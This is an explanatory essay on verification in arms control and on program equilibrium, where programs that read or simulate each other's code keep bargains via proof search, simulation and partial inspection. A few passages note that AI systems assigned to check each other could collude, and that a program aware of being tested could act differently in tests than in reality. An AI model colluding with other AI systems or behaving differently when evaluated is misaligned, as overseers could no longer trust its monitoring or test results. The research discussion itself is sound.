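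In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and more of Iraq's hidden weapons work came to light. The American team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that the weapons programmes had ended by 1996. Saddam hoped to restart them once sanctions were over, so suspicion of Iraq had some basis. But when American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that the programmes were still running, they had almost no direct evidence. They attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things.

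Iraq also refused to prove some things it could have proved. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had helped conceal the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials worry that the inspectors' requests could endanger the regime.

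American officials mostly took Saddam's obstruction as a sign of guilt. How strong a sign it was depends on how likely he would have been to obstruct inspectors if he had no weapons. Suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that he has weapons, and a 90% chance that he would block a palace visit if he did. If the chance of his blocking it without weapons is 10%, a blocked visit raises the chance that he has them to 90%. If he fears assassination and the chance of his blocking it without weapons is 80%, a blocked visit raises the chance that he has them to only 53%.

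The last months before the invasion cast doubt on Coe and Vaynman's view that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections, some in palaces, and found no stockpiles. Their chief, Hans Blix, asked for more months but did not get them. Since 1998, American law had made removing Saddam a policy goal, so he had little reason to expect that full cooperation would save him.

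Saddam also told an FBI interviewer after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Coe and Vaynman think American investigators gave too much weight to Iran and too little to the plots against him. Either way, he had reason to fear what inspections would reveal. A state with several enemies has to consider everyone who might read the inspectors' report, which a model with only two players leaves out.

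### Inspection in 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Its inspectors could visit bases at short notice and count the warheads on a chosen missile, which were covered to hide their design. These visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that Western countries wanted to inspect nuclear bomber bases after helping Ukraine attack them. His complaint was a wartime example of the transparency–security trade-off, although suspending the treaty was also a way to put pressure on the United States.

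Russia also stopped sending the data that the treaty required, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. The State Department still estimated in January 2026 that Russia had not gone far above the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Analysts can count missiles and bombers in satellite images, but not the warheads on each missile, so the estimate was less certain than it would have been with inspectors.

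New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year. President Trump called the treaty a "bad deal", and his officials wanted a new one that would include China and also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China replied that its arsenal was far too small for it to join. These disagreements were about which countries and weapons to limit, not about inspection, which had worked for most of a decade. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

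In October 2026 Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that there was no two-way dialogue with Washington and that the United States had not answered Russia's proposals, according to Ведомости's *Рябков* (2026). The next month Trump, Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks or timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A day later Ryabkov said he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, according to Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026).

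The problem of 1958 has also returned. In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said China had set off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* gives his evidence, a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded at a station 720 km away in Kazakhstan. Yeaw said the tremor did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, and that China had used decoupling to muffle the explosion. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and accused the Americans of wanting an excuse to resume their own tests.

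The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the organisation that monitors the test ban treaty the Senate rejected. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could tell their cause from these data alone. His network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, a tenth of the threshold the Geneva scientists hoped for, but these events were far smaller. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the Americans set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in September to learn what a muffled test looks like. Better instruments may help with future tremors, but they cannot add to what the station recorded in 2020.

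Inspectors could look for radioactive traces at Lop Nor, but the test ban treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Trump has also accused Russia of secret testing, and Russia, like China, denies it. China could invite inspectors anyway, but that would give them access to the site where it developed its nuclear weapons.

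The United States has proposed monitoring the ban on biological weapons in a way that might need no inspectors. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an article in the newsletter malone.news that supports the idea, describes software that would search scientific papers, DNA databases, equipment orders and funding records for signs of weapons work. The article predicted that the proposal would be a centrepiece of the convention's 2026 review conference. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) notes that the convention still had no independent inspection body in November 2026.

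Software that reads public records would not need to enter a secret laboratory, so it would avoid much of the trade-off. But it might miss a programme like the Soviet one, which published little about its real work and bought equipment that civilian institutes also used. It would also raise false alarms. Suppose it checked 10,000 laboratories, five of which were making weapons, and flagged 90% of the guilty ones and 1% of the innocent. It would flag about 100 innocent laboratories along with four or five guilty ones. Somebody would have to visit them all to tell them apart, and the convention has no inspectors.

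## How can programs that read each other keep a bargain?

An inspector at Votkinsk could check which missiles left the factory, but nobody could inspect what Soviet leaders would decide the following year. A computer program's future behavior is easier to check, because its code determines what it will do with any given input. The code is also an ordinary file, so one program can read another's before either acts.

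Many early writers on AI safety expected advanced AI systems to make their promises believable by letting each other, or a trusted third party, check their source code. They pictured systems with elegant, deliberately designed minds, according to Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that systems whose goals fit into a compact formula could go further and merge their formulas, leaving neither with a separate goal to pursue at the other's expense. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls reading each other's source code "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems".

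Leskelä thinks AI systems able to commit in this way could avoid the wars and arms races that states fall into, but doubts that real systems will be this transparent. Game theory gives a fairly precise account of what systems that transparent could achieve.

### The program game

In a program game, players write programs to play a game for them. In the two valley communities' Prisoner's Dilemma, each community gets 2 if both keep the bargain and 0 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the breaker gets 3 and the other gets −1. To play this as a program game, each community submits a program that receives the text of the other's program and answers "keep" or "break".

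Write p(q) for the answer that program p gives after reading program q. If A submits p and B submits q, A's payoff is

u_A(p(q), q(p))

Two programs p\* and q\* form a program equilibrium if A cannot do better with any other program p, so that

u_A(p\*(q\*), q\*(p\*)) ≥ u_A(p(q\*), q\*(p)) for every p

and B cannot do better by replacing q\*. In the ordinary game, B's choice stays the same when A switches from keeping to breaking. In the program game, p appears twice on the right-hand side, because q\* reads it too. A community that submits a treacherous program may change what the other program does.

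McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that makes use of this. Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004 presented it again, according to Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Its rule is to keep the bargain if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise to break it. (A program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text, so it can make the comparison.)

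If both communities submit this copy-matching program, the texts match, both keep the bargain and each gets 2. If A submits any other program, B's program finds a mismatch and breaks the bargain. A then gets 0 if its new program also breaks the bargain and −1 if it keeps it, both worse than 2. The same is true for B. The communities can therefore keep the bargain without a court and without expecting to meet again.

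In the 1960s Rapoport made a similar argument for cooperation. He argued that two fully rational players in the same position will make the same choice, so each should keep the bargain. Many decision theorists dispute this, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. In a program game, a player's choice of program does affect the other player's move, because the other program reads its text before moving.

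The copy-matching program is very fragile, however. Critch notes that if A's programmer adds one comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, the texts no longer match and both programs break the bargain, even though they work in exactly the same way. Versions written in two different programming languages would also break it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a world of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

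Rivals who can negotiate beforehand could agree on one program text and both submit it, much as they would sign one treaty. But this doesn't help systems that meet without a prior agreement. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but then someone would have to examine each one in advance, which is the work the program was supposed to do.

### Programs that look for a proof

A needs to know what B's program will do, however B's programmers wrote it, so A's program could search for a mathematical proof that B's program will keep the bargain. If A's program finds a proof, it keeps the bargain too. Otherwise, it breaks the bargain. Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot, and later writers call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

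Such a program keeps the bargain only when it has a proof that the other program will too, so nobody can cheat it as long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion.

When two of these programs meet, both find a proof and keep the bargain, even though each keeps it only if it first proves that the other will. This is hard to foresee because the proof seems to have to go on forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95% wrongly predicted that both searches would end without a proof and both programs would break the bargain.

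The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". The theorem covers ordinary arithmetic and stronger systems that include it:

If the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P.

For most statements this doesn't help, because the system cannot prove □P → P unless it can already prove P. But with these programs the conditional is easy to prove, because their programmers wrote them to make it true. Let K_A mean "A's program keeps the bargain" and K_B mean "B's program keeps the bargain".

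1. A's program keeps the bargain if there is a proof that B's does, so □K_B → K_A. In the same way, □K_A → K_B.
2. So if there are proofs of both K_A and K_B, both are true: (□K_A and □K_B) → (K_A and K_B).
3. Anyone who has a proof that both programs keep the bargain also has a proof about each of them: □(K_A and K_B) → (□K_A and □K_B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(K_A and K_B) → (K_A and K_B).
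5. This is the conditional in Löb's theorem, with "K_A and K_B" as P. So there is a proof that both programs keep the bargain. Each program finds it, and both do.

Critch and colleagues outline the idea behind Löb's theorem in words, using a sentence S: "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs will keep the bargain." Logicians have a standard method for writing such sentences in arithmetic. If S had a proof, anybody could check it, so there would also be a proof that S has a proof. Together with S, that would give a proof that both programs will keep the bargain, and given such a proof, both would keep it. So if S has a proof, both programs keep the bargain. But this is S itself, so the reasoning has proved S. Since S has a proof, both programs keep the bargain. The argument avoids an endless chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves" because S refers to itself.

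No similar argument makes the pair break the bargain, because these programs need a proof to keep it but not to break it. Critch and colleagues also consider the reverse rule, called CUPOD, which keeps the bargain unless there is a proof that the other program will break it. This rule gives the other program the benefit of the doubt, but when two CUPOD programs meet and can search through long enough proofs, each proves that the other will break the bargain, so both break it. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations that get along mainly because neither understands the other could fall out once they can inspect each other.

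They also suggest how institutions could use the cooperative version. Each would adopt a policy of cooperating once it knew the other would, and would let the other inspect its rules, culture and staff. Both would then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. This prediction would be self-fulfilling, so no court would have to enforce it. The inspection records would have to show how each institution really makes its decisions. Without them, the statement would be no better evidence than the oath English Catholics swore.

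A search through all possible proofs might never end, so a working program has to limit its search. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs still keep the bargain if the limit is high enough, but both break it if the limit is too low for any useful proof.

Computing time is a bigger worry. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of 20 characters, so a program that tried every string in alphabetical order would never reach a proof of realistic length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. That works well if the programmers have foreseen what kind of program theirs will meet.

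Proof-searching programs can keep a bargain even if they are written in different languages or use somewhat different rules of proof. But each keeps the bargain only if it can prove that the other will. If B's program would keep it but its code is too tangled for A's program to prove this, A's program breaks the bargain, and B is in the old position of an honest party that cannot prove its honesty.

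Even tidy code can cause this difficulty. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a proof that the other program is CUPOD, breaks the bargain if it finds one and otherwise keeps it. It will keep the bargain with DUPOC, but only because its search fails. For DUPOC to keep the bargain too, it must prove that a search of the same length as its own will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough for DUPOC to find.

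DUPOC also keeps the bargain with a program that always keeps it. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, since DUPOC could have safely broken the bargain and got 3 instead of 2. Their alternative, PrudentBot, keeps the bargain only if it can prove both that the other program will keep it too and that the other program would break it with a program that always breaks it. A program that always keeps the bargain fails the second test, so PrudentBot takes advantage of it. Someone who objects to exploiting a trusting program may prefer DUPOC. The topic was still under discussion in 2026, in the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

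### Programs that run each other

A program could run a copy of the other program to see what it will do, instead of trying to prove it. In the simplest version, A's program starts by running B's, which starts by running A's, and so on, so neither ever gives an answer.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) stops the regress with a program that has a small probability ε of keeping the bargain without checking anything. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its answer.

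Suppose both communities submit this program with ε = 0.1. A's program has a 90% chance of simulating B's, the simulated program has a 90% chance of simulating A's, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs gets the 10% case and answers "keep". The program running it copies that answer, and so does every program further up, until A's actual program keeps the bargain. This takes nine simulations on average, with about a 0.5% chance of needing more than 50. B's program reaches the same answer the same way, so both sides always keep the bargain.

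A cheat gains little from this. If B submits a program that always breaks the bargain, A's program keeps it 10% of the time and otherwise copies the break. B then gets 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, far less than the 2 it would get from honest play. Always breaking would beat honest play only if ε were above 2/3. A loses 0.1 on average against this cheat, a small loss that a proof-searching program would avoid.

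Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds, so two rivals who will meet only once, like Fearon's gunslingers, can get some of the benefit of a long relationship.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this method can work even on programs that nobody can interpret, because it only has to run them. But the simulated program must be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Otherwise, its owner could make it keep the bargain there and break it in reality.

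With three or more players, the simulations multiply in the original method. If each of three programs simulates both of the others except in the 10% case, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. The tenth layer would have more than 350, and the number would keep growing. It would also be hard to tell which program to punish, because A's program might find that B's program breaks the bargain but be unable to determine whether it does so only to punish C's.

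Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation occur. They prove that without a shared list, simulation cannot sustain every bargain that programs can sustain by comparing texts.

### Which programs cooperate with each other?

Rival communities might choose different designs. Oesterheld's 2022 note compares five, including CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that comes closest to an ordinary conditional commitment.

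| Program | It keeps the bargain if | Against a program that always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching program** | the other text is identical to its own | breaks |
| **DUPOC (FairBot)** | it proves that the other will keep | keeps |
| **CIMCIC** | it proves that if it keeps, the other will too | keeps |
| **PrudentBot** | it proves that the other will keep, and would break against a program that always breaks | breaks |
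| **Simulating program** | the other keeps in a simulation, or the small chance ε comes up | keeps |

The copy-matching program keeps the bargain only with an exact copy of itself. Oesterheld shows that any two of the other programs keep it with each other. For example, DUPOC can prove that the simulating program will keep the bargain if DUPOC does. This puts DUPOC in much the same position as when it meets another DUPOC, so Löb's theorem again leads both programs to keep the bargain.

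PrudentBot needs an adjustment to keep a bargain with the simulating program, which has a chance ε of keeping the bargain even with an opponent that always breaks it. The adjusted PrudentBot requires only a proof that the other program would probably break the bargain with such an opponent. If ε is 10%, the simulating program breaks the bargain with that opponent 90% of the time, so its bargain with PrudentBot holds if PrudentBot requires a probability of 90% or less, and fails if it requires 95%.

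This is good news for rivals who build their systems separately. But the researchers designed these programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is obvious what counts as keeping the bargain.

### Too many stable bargains

Real rivals also have to agree on terms, and conditional commitments can make almost any terms stable. Tennenholtz proved this for program games, a result game theorists call a folk theorem. His proof covered programs without loops, which always finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows more general programs and makes the payoffs depend on how long the programs run.

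*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a broader version that is not limited to computer programs. In a two-player game, conditional commitments can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them by some combination of choices, including random ones. They are individually rational if neither player gets less than it could secure for itself whatever the other did. The commitments are voluntary, so each player can still play without one.

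In the valley, each community can guarantee itself at least 0 by breaking the bargain. An even split of the gains, with 2 for each, is therefore stable, but so are much less fair splits. Suppose both communities submit the same program, which has B always keep the bargain and A keep it half the time, but breaks the bargain if the other program's text is different. A then averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. B has no reason to switch, because any other program would get it at most 0. If the program instead has A break the bargain two times out of three, A averages about 2.67 and B averages 0, but B still cannot gain by submitting a different program.

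Mutual betrayal also remains an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always breaks the bargain, A can do no better than to break it too.

Programs that read each other can enforce a bargain, but the communities still have to choose one. If A submits a program that requires 2.5 for A, and B submits one that requires 2.5 for B, the terms conflict and both programs break. Each community gets 0, even though neither has lied and both programs have read each other perfectly. The estates at Augsburg got past such a disagreement by signing vague terms that each side could interpret in its own way, but a program has to produce a definite answer.

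### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied the equilibria that arise when players choose from a fixed library of eight programs, with the same payoffs as in the valley. CooperateBot always keeps the bargain and DefectBot always breaks it. DupocBot and CupodBot are the two proof-searching programs, and TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot respond to their opponent in other ways. The researchers worked out the outcome of every pairing and had software check the proofs. Two results, for DupocBot against DBot and EBot, depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

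Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "keep" and "break" throughout either program turns it into the other, and Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that the two must give opposite answers when they meet. DupocBot never keeps the bargain with a program that breaks it, so DupocBot must break it, and CupodBot, which looks generous, must keep it and gets −1.

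Players could also choose among the programs at random, with fixed probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 basic equilibria, which fall into three connected groups.

| Group | Chance that both keep the bargain | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 100% | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 11/18, or about 61% | 1.5 |
| **Mutual betrayal** | 0% | 0 |

The partly cooperative group has only one symmetric equilibrium. The outcomes of the pairings imply that each player in it submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and CooperateBot and OBot cooperate with each other. In these proportions, all three programs earn the same payoff.

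DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players submit it at least one time in nine. It protects the more trusting programs from exploitation. If a player submits CooperateBot more than two-thirds of the time, the other can gain by always breaking the bargain. OBot can likewise exploit TitForTatBot. A mix of six parts CooperateBot, two parts TitForTatBot and one part DupocBot is just enough to make both kinds of cheating unprofitable.

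Duclaux and colleagues also simulated large populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With these eight programs, every randomly chosen starting population ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of starting populations did. If the unsolved problem about proof length has the opposite answer to the one assumed, the figure for the eight programs is 95.9%.

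These numbers offer two rivals limited reassurance, because the starting populations drew on a library that already contained DupocBot, and programs could spread only through repeated meetings. Two communities that each submit one program for one bargain have no such process, so they would have to find the good equilibrium by negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that AI systems assigned to check each other's work could use this kind of cooperation to collude.

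### Three assumptions

All of this depends on each party running the code it shows. Critch and colleagues assume this, giving each program a valid copy of the other's source code. A real rival could show one program and run another, just as Germany let inspectors into its factories at home while its pilots trained at Lipetsk.

The other side must also be able to learn from the code what the program will do. Researchers can prove things about programs a few lines long, but Cooper and colleagues warn that this may be difficult or impossible for a large neural network. Duclaux and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between their toy programs and today's AI models. In their experiments, each program received the other's complete text, which rivals with secrets to protect might not agree to share.

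Finally, the code must not change after the inspection. In Fearon's model, a program that permanently guaranteed B 60% of every harvest would remove B's reason for preventive war, but only if A could not replace the program once A was strong enough. Leskelä points out that even a permanent program might not be enough, because a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before rewriting itself into a form that others can inspect.

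## How much must each side reveal?

Programs that read each other's complete code can keep a bargain, but rivals with secrets may refuse to show that much. They might agree only to answer some test questions or to say which company trained their systems. These disclosures are enough only if they would be different when a rival was planning to cheat.

### Inspection that shows only part of a program

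Duclaux and colleagues model incomplete inspection by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of that program's code. This belief lists the programs the other side might have submitted, with a probability for each. For example, A's program might receive the belief that B's program is DupocBot with 70% probability and DefectBot with 30%.

τ_A(q) is the belief about B's program that A's program receives when B submits q. If A can inspect everything, τ_A(q) gives q a probability of 100%. If A can inspect nothing, τ_A(q) is the same whatever B submits.

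An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that leaves what the other side observes unchanged. A has undetectable deviations if, for every program p it might submit, every belief μ its program might receive and each action x, there is some program r such that

τ_B(r) = τ_B(p) and r(μ) = x

In other words, r looks the same as p to B, but does x.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both parties can deviate in ways the other cannot detect, and each settles on one program rather than choosing at random, the stable outcomes are the same as in the game without inspection. This leaves mutual betrayal as the only stable outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

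To prove this, suppose both programs keep the bargain and each community gets 2. A can replace its program with one that looks the same to B but breaks the bargain. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still keeps the bargain, and A gets 3. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium.

They also prove that if one party, A, has undetectable deviations, then in any such equilibrium A must play its best reply to whatever B does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means breaking the bargain. B will then break it too, because doing so guarantees B at least 0, while keeping it would give B −1. So the bargain fails if even one party can cheat undetectably, however open the other is.

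So the amount of material a party hands over is a poor guide to how much it has revealed. A could publish 99% of its code and still be able to deviate undetectably if the other 1% decides whether to keep the bargain. Test questions have the same weakness as simulations. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if a program cannot tell a test from the real situation, which is why evaluation awareness in AI systems worries them.

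The theorem's condition is demanding, however. Every result B's inspection can give must fit both a program that keeps the bargain and one that breaks it. If the rules allow only eight programs, this is impossible once the inspection can give more than four results. A rival that can write any program has far more that would look alike to B.

### How transparency affected cooperation in experiments

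Most inspections would show something useful but not everything. To study these cases, Duclaux and colleagues reused the eight programs and the payoffs from their experiment with full inspection, but varied two things.

One was how cautious the programs were. A program with 80% caution keeps the bargain only if it assigns at least 80% probability to the other program being one with which it would keep the bargain.

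The other was transparency, the share of the uncertainty about the other side's program that inspection removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions. An inspection with 33% transparency provides about as much information as one of those answers, which would typically leave four candidates.

They also compared inspection based on the programs' behaviour, which tended to mix up programs that acted alike, with inspection based on the structure of their code, which tended to mix up programs that were written alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed.

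| Caution | Inspecting behaviour | Inspecting code |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 14% | 7% |
| **60%** | 29% | 20% |
| **70%** | 44% | 37% |
| **80%** | 48% | 57% |
| **90%** | 66% | 79% |
| **100%** | 100% | 100% |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With 80% caution and inspection of behaviour, mutual betrayal was the only stable outcome at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation also became stable, and every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. Mutual betrayal remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

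Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual betrayal. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges when programs inspected behaviour: around 3% transparency with 70% caution, 13–15% with 80% caution, and 34–37% with 90% caution. In these ranges, populations cycled among four programs without settling, and both sides kept the bargain only about a fifth of the time.

These results also depend on the unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If its answer is the opposite of what Duclaux and colleagues assumed, there is no single threshold. At higher levels of caution, full cooperation is then stable in some ranges of low transparency, unstable as transparency rises, and stable again at high transparency, so more inspection would usually help, but not always.

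The experiment suggests that cautious parties need to see more of each other's code, and that a party that insists on certainty needs to see all of it. It doesn't show that rivals in general need to reveal about half, because both sides knew all eight programs in advance and neither could write a ninth designed to look like DupocBot.

Very little information can be enough if it is the right kind. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only one number, a measure of how different the two programs are. One of the paper's examples uses the valley's Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 added to every payoff, which doesn't affect the players' choices.

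In this example, each community chooses a threshold, and its program keeps the bargain if the reported difference is at or below that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both communities choose a threshold of 1, both always keep the bargain and each gets 2 in the valley's payoffs.

Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to break the bargain more often. The gap is now 0.1, so A keeps the bargain 80% of the time and B keeps it 90% of the time. A gains 3 when B cooperates and loses 1 when A itself cooperates, so it averages 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, slightly less than before. A cannot become less cooperative without becoming less like B, and B's program responds by cooperating less.

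The paper proves that one number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full inspection, provided it measures the right kind of difference. In the proof, the number is 0 if the other side submitted the agreed program and 1 if it did not. Somebody has to calculate this number. A mediator could calculate and report it without showing either side the other's code, but both sides would have to trust the mediator.

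### How likely must detection be?

How good an inspection needs to be depends on how much a cheat could gain. As an illustration, take the valley's Prisoner's Dilemma again, where honest parties get 2 each and a successful cheat gets 3. Suppose that inspection reveals a planned breach with probability d before either side acts. If B learns of A's plan, B breaks the bargain too and A gets 0. Cheating is then worth 3(1 − d) to A, so it does not pay if

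3(1 − d) ≤ 2, or d ≥ 1/3

A fairly poor inspection is enough here, because a cheater gains only 1 and risks losing 2. But if successful cheating were worth 100, inspection would have to catch at least 98% of planned breaches to remove the incentive to cheat, since that requires 100(1 − d) ≤ 2. A party that could take the whole valley permanently by cheating once would be closer to this second case.

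Inspections can also raise false alarms. Suppose that when both parties are honest, there is still a probability f that an alarm goes off and both abandon the bargain. Honest parties then get only 2(1 − f) each on average. This also makes cheating relatively more attractive, so the condition becomes

3(1 − d) ≤ 2(1 − f), or d ≥ (1 + 2f)/3

If false alarms occur 10% of the time, honest parties get 1.8 each, and inspection has to catch 40% of planned breaches instead of a third.

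False alarms matter more when the stakes are high, because an inspector who must catch nearly every cheat will probably raise the alarm on weak evidence. Suppose cheating is worth 100, and the inspector can catch enough cheats only by accepting false alarms 40% of the time. Detection then has to reach 98.8%. Even if it does, honest parties average only 1.2 each, because false alarms end 40% of their bargains.

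### Revealing a secret only to a partner who cannot exploit it

Better inspection usually means revealing more. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by proving how strong it is, but the inspection that measured its army would also show its rival where to attack.

Their example can be set in the valley with invented figures. The whole valley is worth ten harvests, and each side would lose the equivalent of two in a war. A has to make B an offer but does not know whether B is weak, with a 30% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 70% chance. On average, war is worth one harvest to a weak B and five to a strong one.

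Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong. If A offers 5 harvests, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps the other 5. If A offers 1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 9, while a strong B fights and leaves A with 1. The low offer is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 harvests to A on average, so A makes it. If B is strong, they go to war and destroy four harvests.

B could try to avoid this by letting A's inspectors in. Economists have shown that, under a range of conditions, the ability to prove one's strength is enough, because strong parties prove it and everyone else can treat a refusal as a sign of weakness.

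But suppose B has a weak point in one of two places. While A has to guess which, it won't risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If inspectors find the weak point, A will attack it and B will lose three harvests. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, a strong B would end up with only 5 − 3 = 2 harvests if it proved its strength, so it would rather keep its secret and fight.

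In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party submits a commitment device, such as a program, that reads the other's device before deciding what to reveal and what to do. B's device reveals B's secrets only if A's device commits A to reveal its own secrets and carry out the agreed split. If A submits any other device, B's device reveals nothing and acts to hold down A's payoff. A therefore cannot learn where the weak point is and then attack it, because a device that would do this never receives the information.

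They prove that such devices can sustain any feasible bargain in which each party, given what it privately knows, expects at least as much as it could get if the others tried to hold it down. Those include every efficient bargain that meets this condition, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse. In an earlier model by the economist Françoise Forges, parties could make conditional commitments but could not prove what they privately knew, so a bargain also had to give nobody a reason to lie. That requirement can rule out the efficient bargains.

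The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- A party can keep its information secret, but it cannot present false information as true.
- Each device can recognise the other devices, and its owner has to do what it decides.
- The parties agree at the start on how likely each possible secret is.
- They share a source of random numbers that nobody can rig.

In the proof, each device cooperates only with the exact devices the parties agreed on, so it is as fragile as the copy-matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a more flexible version based on Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability ε at each level of simulation, it reveals its information and cooperates without the usual checks. A cheat can exploit this, but can gain at most

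u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 3 and ε is 1%, the limit is about 0.06.

With conditional disclosure, a party reveals its secrets only to a partner that has made the right commitment, but the partner cannot forget them afterwards. B therefore has to trust that A's commitment will still bind A next year, when A will still know where the weak point is. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency and commitment their model needs, so it describes an ideal rather than a method any treaty has used.

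### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

The scan at Votkinsk was a crude version of a zero-knowledge proof. A real one would be very useful if Coe and Vaynman are right that rivals can always reach an agreement when inspection reveals only whether someone is cheating.

An inspector would normally have to measure a nuclear warhead to confirm that it is real, but the measurements would reveal its design. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* notes that past treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers because they had no reliable way to verify that a country had dismantled its warheads.

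One solution is an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurements but shows only a green or red light. The owner has to worry that the machine will leak the measurements, and the inspector has to worry that the owner has rigged the light.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) uses marbles to explain an alternative. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she chooses a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals.

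If the totals match, Bob can be fairly sure that the bags matched too. If Alice had put unequal numbers in one pair of buckets, there was a 90% chance that Bob would have counted that pair and caught her. He still doesn't know how many marbles were in the bags, because he never saw how many were in the last two buckets beforehand.

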